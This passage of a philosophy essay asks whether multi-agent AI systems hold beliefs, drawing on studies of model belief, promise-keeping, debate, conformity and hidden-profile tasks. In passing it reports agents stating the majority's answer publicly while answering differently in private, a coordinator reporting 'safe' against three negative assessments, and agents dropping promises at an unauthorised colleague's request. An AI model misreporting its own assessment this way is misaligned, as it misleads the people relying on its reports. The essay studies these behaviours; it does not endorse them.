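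Smolin and Wilder tested a related prediction in much more detail. They gave nine models 500 cases of each of three kinds: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a particular player in a hidden-role game was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. They asked 16 questions about each case, three about probability and thirteen about decisions. Some of the decisions were equivalent. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability was above one third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to consider a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. At probability p, the bet is worth 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is more than one third. So a model with a settled degree of belief should make the same choice in all the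 equivalent decisions.

Smolin and Wilder used a model's answers to some of the questions to estimate its degree of belief in each case as a single number between 0 and 1. They then used that number to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions also remained accurate for kinds of case not used to fit the method. Less capable models were much harder to predict, and they often changed their decision when the same choice appeared as a bet.

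This is strong evidence for an interpretationist, at least about one-off decisions. A functionalist should be more cautious because the experiment mainly tests whether a state guides decisions, and a belief must also respond to evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tests how nine open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, respond to evidence. A model might see the outcomes of 100 coin tosses, read a count of them, or learn only the rate of heads. Even when models had equal evidence, its form affected how their predictions changed with further evidence. The largest models did no better than the smallest. These models seem to have states that respond to evidence, but less consistently than an ideal believer's would. Human beliefs are not ideal either, so I think a functionalist who credits people with beliefs should probably credit the most capable models with some too.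 None of these tests will persuade someone who thinks that having beliefs requires conscious experience.

Even if the agents have beliefs, their votes may not express them. Developers often assign agents roles, such as critic or advocate, and a critic may write that the seals are unsafe because that is its job. Beckmann and Butlin report research in which models played historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely the same. Such an agent is like the defence lawyer who accepts that a client is innocent without believing it. A summativist would have to find out what the critic believes before counting it as a member who believes the seals are unsafe.

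### Whether agents can commit themselves together

On Gilbert's account, the agents must be able to express willingness, have common knowledge and owe one another something, but none of them has to believe that the seals are safe.

*Acting with AI* (2026), an article about legal liability, denies that current AI systems can be such members, on the grounds that they form no intentions as a "we", have no normative commitments and can't take part in genuine common knowledge. Its source for this is a work from 2004, so the claim needs evidence about present systems. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that language models' words have no literal meaning, because literal meaning requires the speaker to have certain kinds of intention, which language models can't plausibly have. If so, an agent that writes "Agreed" has not expressed willingness to do anything. The experiments on belief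 don't answer this argument, because they didn't test for intentions to mean something.

Agents follow instructions, but this is less of a problem because pressure doesn't cancel a joint commitment. For example, an employee who joins a committee because her manager tells her to is as committed as anyone else. It matters more whether an agent treats its agreement as binding or as another instruction that the next message can replace.

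Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*. In a simulated workplace chat, an AI assistant promises a colleague, Alice, to do something later, such as book a room once an agenda is final. Then someone cancels the request. Only Alice, or someone she or the company's policy authorises, can release the assistant from its promise. Without a stated policy, two of the more capable models dropped the promise in 83 and 89 per cent of runs when another colleague told them to. A smaller model made the opposite mistake, acknowledging Alice's own cancellation but still carrying out the promise in 69 per cent of runs.

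The models did better with help. A paragraph explaining who could cancel a promise raised one model's score on a strict measure from 29 to 49 per cent, and having it also keep a ledger of its promises raised the score to 83 per cent. So at least some agents can keep track of who may release them from a promise. But these were promises by one agent to a person, not commitments among agents, and a system can keep track of an obligation without having one, as a bank's software does when it records customers' debts.

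Software designers have used the term "joint commitment" since the early 1990s, in a weaker sense than Gilbert's. In *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, a team is jointly committed to a goal while its members share certain goals and beliefs. If one member privately concludes that the goal is impossible, the joint commitment ends, but that member must still tell the others. Gilbert (2022) holds in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* that someone who wants to leave a joint activity early needs the others' agreement. A developer could easily program agents to follow Gilbert's rule and to complain when another agent broke it. It would still be unclear whether the complaint was a justified rebuke or just a message that the program required.

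Agents may reach common knowledge more easily than the two generals with their unreliable messenger. If all the agents read one file, and the file states that they all read it, its contents can become common knowledge without any messages. But the software that runs an agent sometimes shortens the agent's context, which may remove an agreement. And if knowledge involves belief, agents without beliefs can't have common knowledge.

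### Whether the people in charge are the operative members

One could avoid these difficulties by treating the people who deploy the system as its operative members and the agents as their equipment. People have beliefs, can make joint commitments, and usually have the authority to overrule the system. If the pump company's three engineers read the agents' report, are convinced by it and approve the seals, a summativist can ascribe the belief to the engineers and ignore the agents.

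This works only when somebody reads the report. Arbel and colleagues point out that agents make countless decisions that no human thinks of, reviews or approves, which is largely why people use them. If the agents reject a seal overnight and order another, no engineer has a belief about it that a summativist could count. There could still be a group belief on Gilbert's account, because the engineers could be jointly committed to accepting whatever the system reports, as members of a group can be committed to whatever their leader declares. But the believer would then be the team of engineers, not the ten agents. A person who runs the system alone would have nobody to make a joint commitment with.

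The people responsible for a system may also not be a group in the relevant sense. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox denies that the humans in an organisation with both human and AI members must form a group agent of their own. A company's left-handed staff don't form one, because nothing coordinates them separately from the rest of the company, and replacing all their right-handed colleagues with AI agents wouldn't change that. The people behind the pump company's system may never have met. They might include a programmer at the firm that trained the model, a consultant who wrote the prompts, and an engineer who typed the question.

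Whether people are the operative members also depends on the rules. Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form called the algorithmic corporation, which people would own but AI agents would run. An action would count as the corporation's only if it carried a digital certificate. The owner would give this certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited powers to other agents. The owners might be liable for some harm they could have prevented, but the agents with the certificate would have the authority to settle the corporation's view from day to day. On Tuomela's definition, those agents would be its operative members.

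### Doing without believing members

If AI agents have no beliefs, then a system made up only of AI agents has no beliefs on any summative account or on Lackey's. Premise-based aggregation also fails if it counts beliefs, as Pettigrew's version does, but it works if it counts votes, because an agent can output "yes" or "no" on each premise without believing anything.

A summativist could weaken the claim to say that a system quasi-believes whatever most of its agents quasi-believe. This borrows from Chalmers, who describes the entities we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and so leaves open whether their states are real beliefs. The weaker claim is consistent, but the summativist must still decide whether eight copies of a model are eight quasi-believers or one.

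Functionalism and interpretationism don't require a group to have members with beliefs, or require a way to count its members. If evidence about the seals produces a state that guides what the company orders and ships, a functionalist can say the company has a belief about the seals, whether the eight copies are eight members, one member, or machinery like the company's old database.

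## How each account classifies the beliefs of a multi-agent AI system

Suppose the pump company plans to change the software that puts orders on hold, and has three AI agents review the change. All three accept that the change is safe if and only if it gives correct results, protects customers' data and is reversible. They have read different logs and documents, and each rejects a different condition:

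| | Correct? | Protects data? | Reversible? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Agent 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

This is the discursive dilemma again, in the form that the employees faced when they voted on their pay. Assume that the agents have beliefs, that each running copy counts as a member, and that the table shows what each of them believes. The company could still connect them in several ways:

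1. Ballot: each agent reports only "safe" or "not safe", and a program follows the majority. It blocks the change by three votes to none.
2. Checklist: a coordinator counts the votes on each condition. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the coordinator writes "safe" and releases the change.
3. Agreement: the agents exchange messages and openly agree to report "safe" as the team's finding, although their separate assessments still say otherwise.
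4. Shared file: a test program wrote "safe" in a file of records last week. The entry is in no agent's current context, but the release software reads it. As a result, the system skips an extra backup, books the update for Friday and cancels the help desk's overtime.

The ballot and the checklist produce opposite results from the same judgments, so an engineer who looked only at the final answer would miss the disagreement. *DiscernBench* (2026), which tests AI agents in institutional settings and cites List and Pettit's work, recommends also checking how a system passes on, suppresses or weights its agents' intermediate judgments.

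### What each account implies

The table below gives the belief that each account ascribes to the system. "None" means that the system has no belief about whether the change is safe.

| Account | Ballot | Checklist run by a script | Checklist run by a language model | Agreement | Shared file | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple summativism | not safe | not safe | not safe | not safe | not safe | Most members believe the change is unsafe |
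| Lackey's account | not safe | not safe | safe if only the coordinator is operative | not safe | not safe | Operative members' beliefs count, and their reasons fit together |
| Joint acceptance | none | none | none | safe | none | Only the agreement involves an open commitment |
| Premise-based aggregation | not safe | safe | safe | none | none | Majorities settle whatever questions the system puts to a vote |
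| Functionalism | not safe | safe | safe | depends on later steps | safe | Evidence produces the state, and the state guides the system |
| Interpretationism | not safe | safe | safe | depends on later steps | safe | This belief best predicts what the system will do |

Simple summativism classifies the system's belief the same way throughout because the reviewers' beliefs never change. It implies that the checklist system releases a change it believes to be unsafe. A summativist can say that the system has accepted that the change is safe without believing it.

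The agents have different reasons for thinking the change unsafe, so Lackey's account also requires checking whether those reasons are compatible. They are, since a change could give wrong results, expose data and be irreversible at once. Each agent rejects the other two agents' reasons, but its own belief doesn't rest on that rejection. The museum guards who all thought the thief was a man were in a similar position, and Lackey holds that they had a group belief.

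On Gilbert's account, agents who only send their answers to a coordinator have not made a joint commitment. If they had first openly agreed to treat the coordinator's result as the team's view, the system would believe "not safe" in the ballot and "safe" in the checklist, provided that AI agents can make joint commitments at all. The agreement fails de Ridder's amended version, which also requires the agents to regard it as a reliable way to reach the truth. They can hardly do so if they have agreed to contradict their own assessments.

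For premise-based aggregation, the table counts only the premises the system bases its view on, because otherwise the system would believe "safe" in every column. The interpretationist verdicts are for an observer who, like the pump company's customer, can't see how the system works.

The table's functionalist classifications are based on the assumption that the result not only releases the change but also guides several later steps, as the entry in the shared file does. The agreement is hard to classify because the evidence did not lead the agents to say "safe". If the system reports "safe" to its managers but makes an extra backup and keeps engineers on call, a functionalist should say that it believes the change is unsafe. If it drops every precaution, it acts as if the change were safe, but the state that guides its actions still doesn't come from evidence.

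### A script or a language model as coordinator

If the checklist's coordinator is a ten-line script, no member of the system believes the change is safe. Anyone who accepts the functionalist verdict must then reject correlativism. If the coordinator is a language model, it may believe what it writes, in which case the system has a fourth member that disagrees with the other three.

Simple summativism still implies that the system believes the change is unsafe, because three of its four members believe this. Faria's liberal version, which requires only one believer, implies that the system believes both that the change is safe and that it isn't. If the company's rules give the coordinator sole authority over the system's view, operative-member summativism implies that the system believes the change is safe. So does Lackey's account, because the coordinator's reasons, the three majorities,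 are consistent with one another.

Replacing the script with a language model can therefore reverse these classifications even if the system behaves exactly as before. A functionalist will think this counts against summative accounts. A summativist can reply that a company also changes when it replaces a rule with a manager who has opinions.

But the language model may not believe that the change is safe. It may have read three reports that the change is unsafe, and written "safe" only because it was prompted to follow the tally. The tally is weak evidence. Suppose that each condition has a 50 per cent chance of holding before the agents vote, and that each agent judges a condition correctly four times out of five, independently of the others. A condition that wins by two votes to one is then 80 per cent likely to hold. If the conditions are independent, the probability that all three hold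 is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so a coordinator that reasoned well would be almost undecided about whether the change is safe.

An engineer could test whether the coordinator believes the change is safe by copying its context and offering the copy a series of bets on the change, much as Smolin and Wilder did with their models. If the copy bet against the change, the coordinator would have accepted that the change was safe without believing it, so no member would believe it.

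### Public statements and private answers

Agents sometimes tell their team an answer that differs from the one they give privately, even without any instruction to deceive. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, compared the answers agents gave their team with those they gave in a separate query, where they were told that nobody would see the answer. Nine models worked on problems in which each agent had only some of the clues. Some teams had instructions to answer honestly, some had none, and some had instructions to value cohesion. As the pressure to conform increased, agents whose private answer differed from the majority's were more likely to state the majority's answer.

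Mansuri and colleagues use a simple model to work out when a team can recover from a shared mistake. Suppose nearly everyone is wrong and a few agents privately have the right answer. In each round, an agent with the right answer hides it with probability *c*. An agent that does so adopts the majority's answer in private too with probability *a*. With probability 1 − *c*, it states its own answer, and open dissent of this kind corrects the team at a net rate γ. Each round therefore multiplies the number of agents with the right answer by

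1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ.

This is greater than 1 only if *c* is below γ/(γ + *a*). For example, if *a* is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the threshold is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If dissenters hide their answers more often than that, the right answer dies out.

In most of the tests, discussion did help less as teams moved further above their own threshold. The researchers also intervened in four models. The benefit of discussion almost disappeared when they made dissenters always hide their answers. Making dissenters always speak helped only GPT-4o-mini, the one model whose public and private answers had diverged.

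A summativist would want to count the agents' private answers, and Gilbert would want to count their public ones, but neither count settles what the group believes. An agent that repeats the majority's answer hasn't necessarily joined in a commitment to uphold it. Mansuri and colleagues do not claim that the private answers are what the models believe, since those answers may depend on the wording of the query. The rate *a* is also relevant to Gilbert and Pilchman's expectation that people who express a view on a group's behalf will often come to share it. The agents' private answers often moved to the majority's along with their statements. However, the two answers came from separate calls to the model in the same round, so the experiment does not show that making the statement changed the private answer.

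### Voting and debate

The company could also let its reviewers argue before they vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether this helps. They gave seven sets of questions to groups of five copies of a small model. A single copy of a Qwen model averaged 72.1 per cent, the best form of debate 73.8 per cent, and a majority vote without discussion 76.9 per cent. With a Llama model, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4 per cent.

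Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which debate does not change an agent's chance of being right, on average. Each agent has a weight for each answer and chooses an answer at random in proportion to the weights. When it receives another agent's answer, it adds 1 to its own weight for that answer. Suppose two agents each give the right answer a weight of 3 and the wrong one a weight of 2, so each has a 0.6 chance of being right. The first agent has a 0.6 chance of receiving the right answer, which raises its chance of being right to 4/6, and a 0.4 chance of receiving the wrong one, which lowers it to 3/6. Its average chance of being right after the exchange is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before.

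The model assumes that right and wrong answers sway agents equally. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that debate improves the average if agents give more weight to confident peers and confidence correlates with accuracy. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory that debate can beat voting under certain conditions. According to *When Debate Helps* (2026), at least one agent has to propose a correct answer, and the final step has to choose it on its merits rather than by counting how many agents repeat each answer. In the software review, a good argument from Agent 1 about wrong results should settle the matter, however many agents missed the error.

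Debate also affects how far the members differ from the group. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate 2,400 questions, and compared them with copies that reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's. They ran this comparison with three models. Debate was at most 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the agents' initial vote. Compared with separate reconsideration, it raised by 3.1 to 7.4 points the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer.

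In a longer, twelve-round version, between 94 and 99 per cent of the groups whose members initially disagreed became unanimous, compared with about 36 per cent when members reconsidered separately. By the formula that discounts correlated judges, three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters. The models were small, and larger ones might stay more independent. But if the company's reviewers behaved the same way, they would probably all reach the same answer, and summative and non-summative accounts would then agree about what the system believed.

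Lackey's coherence condition is hard to apply to these systems because it concerns what members' beliefs are really based on, which a transcript may not reveal. Batra and colleagues also interrupted agents that had just read their peers' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Among the Qwen agents that went on to change their answer in a debate, 65.4 per cent already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22.3 per cent of those that changed it after reconsidering alone. Much of the reasoning that the debating agents wrote afterwards therefore can't have led them to their answer.

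### Evidence that no agent has in full

The three reviewers each have an opinion on every condition. In many other systems, each agent has only some of the evidence and no opinion on the rest. Social psychologists use the "hidden profile" task to study this situation in people. In this task, the facts everyone knows point to the wrong option, and the facts that only one person knows point to the right one.

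*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. They all know that West City and East Town are ready to receive people, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the right choice is North Hill.

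Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7 per cent of the time. Human groups had the same difficulty on three of the tasks, choosing correctly 38.5 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts.

The agents mostly failed because they didn't share what they knew. In a follow-up on 18 tasks, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts in its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent. Under a milder rule, which required agents to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason against the leading option before deciding, GPT-4.1 reached 80 per cent. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may share more readily. In tests run in August and September 2026, Mansuri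 and colleagues found that discussion greatly improved performance on HiddenBench.

A team that sends everyone to East Town is much like Brown's detectives. Its members' information implies that North Hill is the right choice, so the team distributedly believes this on the logicians' definition. But no part of the team has drawn that conclusion, and functionalists and interpretationists will say the team believes East Town is best. The same models usually reached the right conclusion once forced disclosure put the facts in one place, which supports the functionalist and interpretationist view of what was missing.

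However, bringing facts together isn't always enough. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) treats disclosing evidence and using it as separate obstacles, and cites a study in which an AI facilitator got people to share more without improving their decisions. Facts can also get lost in discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), teams of agents misjudged 19.2 per cent of the moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts.

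*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) cites a result that agents can exchange probabilities instead of the evidence itself if their evidence is independent. Suppose a software change has a prior probability of 0.5 of being safe, and two agents with independent evidence each arrive at a probability of 0.8. Each agent's evidence favours safety by four to one, so together it favours safety by sixteen to one, and the combined probability is 16/17, or about 0.94. If belief requires a probability of at least 0.9, neither agent believes that the change is safe, but a script that combined their probabilities would put the system in a "safe" state. That state would have much better support than the checklist's two-to-one votes.

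### Group size

A company that tests a system with three reviewers may later run it with thirty. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how the number of agents affects what a group settles on. In their game, agents meet in random pairs and each chooses one of two words. Both gain 100 points if they choose the same word and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, which allows for 1,365 possible memories. For each of four models, they recorded the probability of choosing each word given each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of many sizes.

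They ran the game 1,000 times for each of eleven pairs of words, with 24 agents in each group. Playing the game sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes created one. GPT-4o agents began with no preference between "White" and "African", but the probability that a group settled on "African" was 0.599 for groups of three, 0.720 for groups of ten, and 0.981 for groups of 100. Groups of 1,000 practically always settled on it. In other cases the group reversed its members' preference. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

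A summativist can easily explain why a reversed preference isn't a case of a group diverging from its members. The "individual preference" is what an agent chooses before it has met any others. By the time a group has settled on a word, nearly all its members are choosing that word too, so the group and its members agree. Also, choosing a word to match a partner isn't the same as believing something. The experiment does show that testing one agent, or a few, can be a poor guide to what a large group will settle on.

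Other work also suggests that adding agents can make matters worse. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that, in groups of 20 to 500 agents, the pull of the majority stayed the same or increased slightly as groups grew, while the pull of the model's own bias tended to weaken. On HiddenBench, discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three but by only 0.6 points in groups of seven, though Li and colleagues tested most group sizes on only a handful of tasks.

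### What engineers mean by a collective belief state

Some engineers say a whole system has a belief state, but they use "belief" in a technical sense. Suppose a language model assigns probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 to the answers A, B and C. Normally it would pick one, perhaps A, and ignore the rest. In *Stream of Belief*, Yao, Dong and Du (2026) propose a method in which the model instead mixes, in those proportions, the lists of numbers that represent A, B and C, and continues from the mixture. They call the mixture a belief token, and a block of 384 belief tokens an agent's belief.

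The joint state is the collection of all the agents' blocks. In each cycle, every agent rewrites its block after reading the others' blocks, and then rewrites it again on its own. Yao and colleagues look for a collective belief state in which further communication changes almost nothing. The agents don't have to agree in this state. In one example, four agents had to work out whether two points in a network were connected, and each could see only some of the links. The blocks stopped changing after six cycles, when three agents would have answered "yes" and one "no". The system answered "yes" by majority vote.

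The method performs fairly well. With one Qwen model, it answered 76.3 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 73.7 per cent for a debate in words. On a set of mathematics problems, it scored 77.2 per cent and the debate scored 86.4 per cent. But a philosopher would hesitate to call a block a belief, because it contains answers that the agent is about to reject. It is more like a train of thought. The collective state is a list of the members' states rather than the belief of one further believer, and the system turns it into an answer by taking the majority, as a simple summativist would. The majority answer does not affect the agents' blocks, and before the end the system uses it only to decide when to stop. A functionalist would therefore have to see what the company did with the answer before calling it a belief of the system.

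### Testing whether a system-level state works as a belief

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List proposes that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, with social instead of electronic hardware. A court and a computer system can both take in information from several sources, combine it and revise their view. List notes that researchers on multi-agent systems have mostly studied how agents interact, and less often whether the system as a whole becomes an agent.

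List holds that a system must actually meet the conditions in his definition to be an agent. Our being able to interpret it as an agent is good evidence that it is one, but doesn't make it one. He also argues that if we can't explain an organisation's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think it is one. This argument gives little support for treating the checklist run by a script as an agent, because an engineer can explain the release by reading ten lines of code. It may give more support for treating a system of hundreds of agents as an agent itself, if nobody can follow their messages.

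Engineers can also copy an AI system and change one thing at a time, which would be impossible with a board of directors. The results could show whether the entry "safe" in the shared file functions as a belief, but they would not persuade a summativist or someone who thinks that belief requires experience. It would be sensible to run these tests after the system has settled, because *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that agents may keep revising their answers after a majority has formed.

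One way to test whether the entry is a belief is to change the evidence. An engineer could give the test program a log in which the new software miscalculates an order. If the entry is a belief, it should change to "not safe", and the system should restore the extra backup and the help desk's overtime. If the entry stays and the update goes ahead, the entry is more like a standing order. The same test works on the checklist. If Agents 1 and 2 both conclude from the log that the results are wrong, the condition about results fails by two votes to one, and the coordinator should no longer write "safe".

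Another test is to delete the entry and change nothing else. If the system carries on as before, the entry was only a record of something stored elsewhere. If the system now makes the extra backup, the entry was affecting its behavior. However, the release software might simply crash if the entry is missing, which would show that it needs an entry but not that the entry's content matters. Changing "safe" to "not safe" is therefore a better test. If the system later reruns its tests and corrects the false entry, that is further evidence that the entry responds to the facts.

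An engineer could also replace the agents one at a time with fresh copies that have the same documents. If the system's view stays the same each time, it doesn't depend on a particular running copy. Replacing an agent with a different model is a harder test, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In the checklist, the engineer could replace the language model with the script. If all the later steps stay the same, the system didn't need the coordinator to believe anything. If they change, the coordinator was probably adding its own judgment to the tally.

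Even a thermostat could pass tests like these, so the engineer should also change the system's goal. Suppose the company wants a faulty update for a training exercise. A system that believes the change is safe should now reject it and look for another. If it releases the change anyway, the entry means something closer to "release this" than to "this is safe".
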